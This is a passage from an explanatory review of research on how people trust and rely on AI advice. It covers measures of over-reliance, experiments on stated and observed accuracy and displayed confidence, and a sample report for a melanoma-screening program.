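| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

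Suppose Dr Dahl, choosing only between "melanoma" and "harmless", writes down her own answer before she sees the program's. On the 80 moles the program gets right, her first answer is right for 68 and wrong for 12, and she switches on 2 of those 12. On the 20 it gets wrong, her first answer is right for 15 and wrong for 5, and she never switches. She still agrees with the program on 75 moles, but she agreed on 73 of them before seeing its answer. Her relative AI reliance is 2 out of 12, or 17%, and her relative self-reliance is 15 out of 15, or 100%. The program has raised her accuracy only from 83% to 85%. Her over-reliance rate of 25% is misleading, because she made all five of the errors it counts before seeing the program's answer.

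Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on the AI less when they have to commit to an answer first. Twenty of the 22 studies used this design, so they may underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's output appears immediately.

Counting the two kinds of error separately is still worthwhile. Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people which features mattered most to a model made their reliance slightly more appropriate overall. People rejected right answers less often but followed wrong ones slightly more often, which could be a bad trade-off in medicine.

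### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI's answers but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. One student explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But among people who saw the same kind of explanation, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and a non-significant −0.17 in the third. This can happen if some groups trust the AI more and agree with it more, while the more trusting people within each group agree with it less. A researcher who looked only at the overall correlation would have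 concluded that a person's trust rating predicts their reliance.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant got the first four questions all right for some people and all wrong for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the person was confident in. Among people who never learned the correct answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that chance could explain. However, people did rate the two assistants differently on how deceptive they were.

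When people learned the correct answer after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%. Reliance now matched the assistant's record, but everyone the assistant persuaded on the last question still counts as over-relying on it. That seems unfair to those who had just seen it get four out of four right. Measures that depend on outcomes count a reasonable decision as a mistake if it turns out badly, so researchers need many decisions per person, including some with a sign that the system might be wrong.

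### How studies of appropriate trust measure it

Measuring appropriate trust requires knowing both how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 65 papers on the subject from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% used people's own reports of their trust, 26% used their behaviour and 20% used both. The remaining 14% were theoretical and had no user study.

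Studies that used self-reports most often varied a system's reliability and checked whether trust ratings changed with it. One study, for example, used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. This approach shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it is at the right level. As Mehrotra and colleagues note, people can trust a perfect system slightly more than a nearly perfect one and still trust both far too little.

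Of the papers with a user study, 45% focused on detecting too much trust, and many overlooked the problem of people trusting a system too little. A researcher who counts only over-reliance would give a perfect score to someone who ignores the system completely. About a third of the studies measured trust only once, so they could not show whether people adjusted their trust with experience.

Most definitions of trust also require that people have something to lose. About 78% of the user studies included some risk, usually the loss of points or a bonus payment. People who follow a program's advice about skin moles to earn points may behave differently when the mole is their own.

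Mehrotra and colleagues suggest combining questionnaires with behavioural measures. If the two disagree, the researcher at least knows to look for a reason other than trust, such as the students having no other help at night.

### Comparing a seven-point rating with a percentage

Suppose a doctor rates her trust in a program at 5 out of 7, and the program is 80% accurate. To say whether she trusts it too much or too little, a researcher has to put both numbers on one scale. The usual conversion is:

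rescaled rating = (rating − 1) / 6

Her rating of 5 becomes 67%, which suggests that she trusts the program too little. But the conversion is arbitrary. A rating of 4 becomes 50%, though someone who gives a 4 probably means moderate trust, and a program that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing.

Real data from the study by Scharowski and colleagues illustrate the problem. The working chatbot answered every question correctly, and its average trust rating of 4.57 converts to 60%, so by this measure viewers under-trusted it by 40 percentage points. But the viewers may have been sensible, because the questions were very easy, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and a few right answers to such questions are weak evidence that a chatbot is usually right.

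It is also unclear which performance metric a trust rating should match. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK each judge an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions, as part of an experiment on disclosing a model's limitations. They rescaled the trust ratings to 0–1 and compared them with accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. Ratings of individual predictions averaged 0.70 and came closest to the accuracy people had experienced. Ratings on a 30-item trust scale averaged 0.73 and mostly came closest to recall. Ventura and colleagues suspect these matches may be chance. A rating of about 0.7 is likely to be near at least one of several metrics.

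Even with a perfect conversion, no single trust rating would be correct for a given accuracy, because the same accuracy can justify more trust where there is no dermatologist than where there is a good one.

Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking people to estimate the system's accuracy in per cent. If the system is right 80% of the time, an estimate of 90% is 10 points too high. But these estimates measure only what people believe about the system's performance, and trust is supposed to involve more than that.

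### Whether people separate trust from accuracy

Ventura and colleagues asked for all of these judgements. For each lesion, people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The correlations were very high:

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust and trustworthiness | 0.93 |
| Trustworthiness and estimated accuracy | 0.91 |
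| Trust and estimated accuracy | 0.87 |

The averages were also almost the same, at 70 for trust, 70 for trustworthiness and 72 for accuracy. Ventura and colleagues merged the first two into one measure and concluded that people may not reliably distinguish the three concepts without more guidance. If so, some studies that report trust may instead be measuring how accurate people think a system is.

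However, this study gave people little reason to separate thinking that the AI was probably right from being willing to depend on it. They saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, all of which bear mainly on whether the prediction was right. The only bonus was for estimating accuracy well. Nobody had to act on a prediction, and the moles were not their own.

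A better test would vary something other than accuracy. Researchers could describe two programs that assess skin moles, both with the same test results, and say that the maker of one secretly sells patients' photographs. If people judged the programs equally accurate but trusted the one whose maker sells photographs less, they would be separating trust from accuracy.

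## How a reported score changes people's trust

In most experiments on this question, people make a series of judgements with an AI model's help, and the researchers vary what they tell different groups about its performance. If all the groups see the same cases and predictions, any difference in trust that is too large to be chance must come from what the researchers told them.

### Stated accuracy before and after people see results

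Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a profile and predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

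In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 dates. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models and picked dates on which all four made identical predictions. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%, but not which predictions were right.

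Before the feedback, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Those told it was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like those told nothing. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement rates and 6.1% in switch rates. After the feedback, these shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%, though both effects were still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

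These effects are small, and people used the model too little whatever accuracy figure they had heard. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that people who had heard no figure switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements. Suppose someone gets 60% of dates right and the model gets 80% right, with independent errors. She alone is right on 12% of dates (0.6 × 0.2), and the model alone is right on 32% (0.4 × 0.8). Switching every time they disagree would raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points, but switching in a random 30% of disagreements would raise it by only 6. Almost everyone would have gained by switching more, since only 68 of the 1,994 people did as well as the model on the first 20 dates.

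In the second experiment, 757 people saw the model be right either 55% or 100% of the time. Among those who saw it get everything right, people who had been told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60%. Among those who saw it get 55% right, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were further apart (50% and 90%), and they made a difference even when people had seen the model get 55% right. Observed accuracy affected reliance at both levels of stated accuracy.

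It is partly sensible for people to rely less on a model's stated accuracy after seeing it do worse. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 11 or fewer out of 20 predictions right less than once in 10,000 times, so someone who sees 55% should conclude that the stated 90% doesn't apply to these cases. It gets 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so an observed 80% is weak evidence against the stated figure. But the effect of stated accuracy also shrank by more than three quarters after an observed 80%, which seems too much for 20 dates. Yin and colleagues worry that a few early mistakes could make people distrust an accurate model.

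People also followed the model more after the feedback in all ten groups, including those who had heard 95% and then seen 80%. If they were comparing observed accuracy with stated accuracy, those groups should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's accuracy with their own, which was usually lower. The analysis was exploratory, and every group got the feedback, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the rise. As an exception, among people who had heard 90% and seen 55%, even those who had done worse than the model did not follow it significantly more.

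### Adding the model's confidence

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the dating task with 1,224 people and showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. The confidence was between 50% and 80% for some groups and between 80% and 100% for others. Stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%.

The table shows the effect of the higher level of each on the last 20 dates. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

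| | Belief that predictions are right | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy varied by 40 percentage points and stated accuracy by only 30, so the two rows are not quite comparable. Per percentage point, observed accuracy still affected switching about three times as much as stated accuracy did. As in the earlier experiments, a high stated accuracy increased switching only if people had also seen the model perform well.

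Displayed confidence changed people's stated belief in individual predictions but had no reliable effect on their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that the wording of the question contributed. People saw a confidence figure between 0 and 1 and then had to give their own belief on the same scale, so they may have stayed close to the figure they had seen.

The comparison is also between people who saw a high-confidence model and people who saw a low-confidence one. A nurse would instead use confidence to decide which of one program's outputs to check. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people did trust a model more when its confidence in a prediction was high.

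In another experiment, displayed confidence clearly affected behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph from three choices. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence differed between groups:

| Average confidence | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in people's accuracy |
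|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (right) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

A reported score that was 10 points too high or too low reduced the benefit people got from having the AI by about 40%. Only about a quarter of those who saw misleading figures recognised the problem, and trust ratings were similar in all three groups.

The two studies may differ because Li's participants had only confidence to go by. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate, so confidence should matter more when it is the only number available.

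Li and colleagues then gave another 126 participants feedback on every practice photograph and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Participants followed an overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. A developer who knows that the confidence figures are wrong should therefore correct them in the software instead of warning users about them.

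### When people have to judge for themselves

People often use a system without being told how well it works. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that people then judge the system by how often it agrees with them. They chose 20 speed dates for which most people confidently make the same prediction, though that prediction is sometimes wrong. Three models agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% and 100% of these dates, respectively, but each was right on exactly 70%.

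The 301 participants then judged ten harder dates, on which the models made identical predictions. People whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed 40% of the time (d = 0.49). They also wrongly considered it more accurate and more competent.

Judging a program by how often it agrees with you is risky in medicine. Suppose a doctor tends to overlook pale melanomas. A program that overlooks the same ones will seem reliable to her, while one that flags them will seem to raise false alarms. She would rely more on the first program, even though it would not help her catch the melanomas she misses.

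In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers revealed after the first 20 dates that the model's accuracy was 50% or 80%. After that, the model's accuracy significantly affected reliance (d = 0.32 for switching), but earlier agreement had no significant overall effect. This is a good argument for publishing a model's accuracy.

In a third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, confidently disagreeing with the model reduced people's reliance on it when they had also been confident about the answers on which they and the model agreed. When they had been unsure of those answers, confident disagreement made no significant difference. Lu and Yin's explanation is that people weigh their agreements and disagreements with the model together. They had expected simpler effects, so this explanation still needs a separate test.

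People need less help when they can recognise a right answer. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people classify 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, first alone and then with a classifier. Its accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. Some people also saw an explanation, which highlighted either the four words that most influenced the classifier or four random words. The 286 valid responses gave these average trust scores from a questionnaire:

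| Accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Participants' trust followed a classifier's accuracy more closely than the quality of its explanations, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. None of the explanations raised trust, and using random words as explanations lowered trust in the classifier with middling accuracy.

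The classifier with 3% accuracy was as informative as the best one, because anyone could reverse its answers and be right 97% of the time. People still rated it as much less predictable.

People's behaviour again differed from their trust ratings. With the best classifier, people who saw the influential words reported less trust than people who saw no explanation, but they switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one more often, at 36% of the opportunities compared with 6%. These percentages come from very few decisions, because the classifier made at most about one mistake per person. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

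### Seeing and correcting mistakes

Yin and colleagues cite earlier work by Dietvorst and others on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms people. But participants in Yin and colleagues' study followed the model more after learning that it was wrong on a fifth of the dates. The findings may be compatible, because a percentage on a feedback screen is much less vivid than seeing a mistake happen.

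Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (July 2026) tested what happens when people correct a system's mistakes as well as see them, in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. The 107 participants saw three rounds of 30 images from a system that was supposed to detect faces and was right on 80% of the images in every round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces.

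People's estimates of the system's accuracy tended to fall between the first round and the last, whether or not they had redrawn the boxes. Those who had were more likely to say that the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving such feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. An earlier version of the study had found this, but in the new experiment neither difference was statistically significant.

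The trend reversed in two further experiments with text, in which 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Its accuracy also stayed at 80%, but people thought it improved from round to round. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a misplaced box feels like cleaning up after the system, while choosing the most relevant words in a passage feels like teaching it how one thinks.

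That can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave the text program no feedback also thought it was improving. The tasks also differ in what people could see. Anyone can spot a missed face at a glance, but people reading a passage also saw the words behind the program's choice and may have come to find its reasoning plausible. In both tasks, people perceived a trend even though the system never changed, so users' impressions are a poor substitute for monitoring.

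The kind of mistakes a system makes may matter as well as how many it makes. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and colleagues, who asked people whether the performance of classifiers in four imaginary applications was acceptable. People generally gave more weight to recall than to precision, though how much more depended on the application. A developer who publishes only accuracy may therefore leave out the figure that matters most to users.

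*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* reports a 2025 experiment by Harris, Capiola and colleagues that compared excusable mistakes with less excusable ones. The 130 participants supervised a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Each screen showed 15 pictures, and participants had 18 seconds to correct the model's errors. Five of the pictures were mislabelled and had a yellow border to mark low confidence. One group saw mislabelled cats and dogs, while the other saw mislabelled squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not been trained to recognise.

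The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. The squirrel group rated their understanding of how the model worked about 0.4 standard deviations higher, but this is weak evidence because Harris and colleagues compared several ratings and only this one differed. The squirrel group also corrected mistakes faster but caught fewer of them, so mistakes that are easier to understand don't necessarily make people better supervisors.

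### From paid volunteers to doctors and chatbots

Nearly all of these participants were online workers or students who spent less than an hour on a task with little at stake. Yin and colleagues, like Rechkemmer and Yin, warn against assuming that doctors would behave the same way. Their finding that a bonus made no difference is weak evidence about medicine, where the stakes are of a different kind.

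Professionals also start from a different level of skill. On their own, Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on only 54% of the first 20 dates, so they had much to gain from a good model. A dermatologist who finds 85% of melanomas has less to gain from a program that finds 90%, and she may be right to overrule it on some patients. If people compare a program with themselves, as Yin and colleagues think they do, the same published score could lead a novice to rely on it and an expert to ignore it.

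Lu and Yin's result may carry over to clinics more easily than the results on observed accuracy. An experimenter can reveal a model's accuracy after 20 cases, but a nurse who sends people home may never learn which of them had melanoma. Without that information, the model's agreement with her own opinion is one of the few signs she has of its accuracy.

The results are harder to extend to language models. The models in these experiments chose between a few fixed answers on a single task, so people could in principle learn how often the models were right. A chatbot's benchmark score is an average over questions that may be very different from the user's, and the chatbot can argue for its answer. The experiment by Jones and colleagues with an AI assistant, described earlier, suggests that feedback matters for language models too, because the assistant's record had a clear effect on its persuasiveness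 only when people learned the correct answers.

### Explaining the score and its limits

People might underuse an accurate system because they don't understand what its accuracy means. He et al. tested this by having 281 people decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another was also told that the system was 75% accurate. A third group was given the figure and a comparison to something about as reliable: a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid.

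Familiar comparisons can make a reported score easier to understand, and they slightly affected people's trust ratings. They did not significantly change how people used the advice, even among those less comfortable with numbers. A second study, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, had the same result.

He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability. In a pilot, 20 people without advice judged only 43% of the applications correctly, which is worse than guessing. This explanation fits Yin and colleagues' account of people comparing the model with themselves, but He and colleagues did not test it directly. They also tried only one level of accuracy. In the dating experiment, stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no more effect than giving no figure, so explaining a figure of 95% might work better than explaining 75%.

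If overconfidence is the problem, people need to learn their own score as well as the system's. Yin and colleagues propose having users attempt the task before they start using a model. A health service could test each nurse on 40 photographs with known diagnoses, half of them melanomas, and then show her how many she and the program each got right. The comparison would be rough, but it would correct a nurse who wrongly thinks she rarely misses a melanoma.

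An explanation can also shift people's judgements of every case without helping them tell the cases apart. In a study by Barilli and others, described by He and colleagues, people rated medical risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 on a seven-point scale. Comparing the risks to drawing a ball from a jar lowered the ratings from 3.5 to 2.5 for the larger risk and from 3.1 to 2.1 for the smaller one. People felt safer about both risks but were no better at distinguishing between them. The same could happen with AI systems, so a trial of a new way to report scores should include a good system and a bad one and check whether the gap in trust between them widens.

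Another approach is to tell people where a system fails. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, published in May 2026, the 418 participants each first got one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three showed two example predictions, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last added a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

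People who saw this demonstration differed significantly from those who saw no examples in both their trust in individual predictions and their estimates of accuracy. The difference on a questionnaire about the system as a whole disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readily people trust AI in general. Ventura and colleagues call the effects inconsistent. Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the demonstration and those who saw the same mix of examples without the warning, which is the comparison that best isolates the warning's effect.

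Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 lesions. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. But some of the set's effect arises simply because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. A person who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70% is 10 points off on a set where the AI is 60% accurate and exactly right on a set where it is 70% accurate, even if they noticed nothing about its performance. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction 5.4%. Participants had no diagnoses to check the predictions against, so it isn't surprising that their trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases.

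Many developers already publish such warnings in model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's intended use, its known limits, and its test results, including results for different groups. Yin and colleagues suggest that a summary of the training and test data could help people judge whether a stated accuracy applies to their situation.

But people may not give that summary much weight. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and others, who asked people to choose between pairs of models that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. People paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, which is what a clinic with unusual patients most needs to know.

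### A report on the melanoma program

Suppose the health service has tested System B on a larger set of photographs and wants to publish the result for clinics. It could write:

| | |
|---|---|
| Task | To decide from one photograph of a mole whether an adult should see a dermatologist. No doctor looks at the photographs that the program clears. |
| People in the test | 9,980 adults without melanoma who accepted a screening invitation at three clinics, and 200 hospital patients with melanoma. Nurses photographed everyone with the same model of phone. |
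| Melanomas found | 180 of 200, or 90% (95% interval: 85% to 93%). Dermatologists found 170 of the 200 from the same photographs. |
| Results by skin type | Light skin: 173 of 190 (86% to 94%). Dark skin: 7 of 10 (40% to 89%), which is too few to show whether the program works. |
| False alarms | About 50 per 1,000 people screened (46 to 55). |
| What to expect | Among 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma, the program finds about 18 melanomas, misses 2 and wrongly flags 500 people. |
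| Not tested | Other phones, blurred photographs, moles under nails, and melanomas too early for any doctor to have suspected them. |

The report leaves out overall accuracy, which is misleading when a condition is this rare.

The experiments are relevant to only some of these lines. They show that a high headline figure makes people follow a system more, though the figure they used was accuracy, not recall. This is a reason to make sure the 90% is correct, but it doesn't show that publishing it leads people to rely on the program appropriately. The finding that people seem to compare a model with themselves gives some indirect support for including the dermatologists' result. A doctor's own score on the same photographs would probably influence her more than her colleagues' average.

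Support for listing untested conditions is weak because Ventura and colleagues found mixed results. Readers may overlook the description of the people in the test, so it should appear near the top.

None of these experiments tested intervals, results by skin type, or counts in place of percentages. They belong in the report because it would mislead readers without them. A clinic that read only "90%" could not know that the test behind that figure included only ten melanomas on dark skin.

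To find out whether the full report helps, the health service could give it to half of its nurses and give the other half only the 90% figure, then ask all of them which of 100 photographs they would send to a dermatologist despite the program's all-clear. If the report works, the nurses who read it should send more of the blurred photographs than the others do, but no more of the sharp ones. If they send more of both, the report has only made them more cautious.
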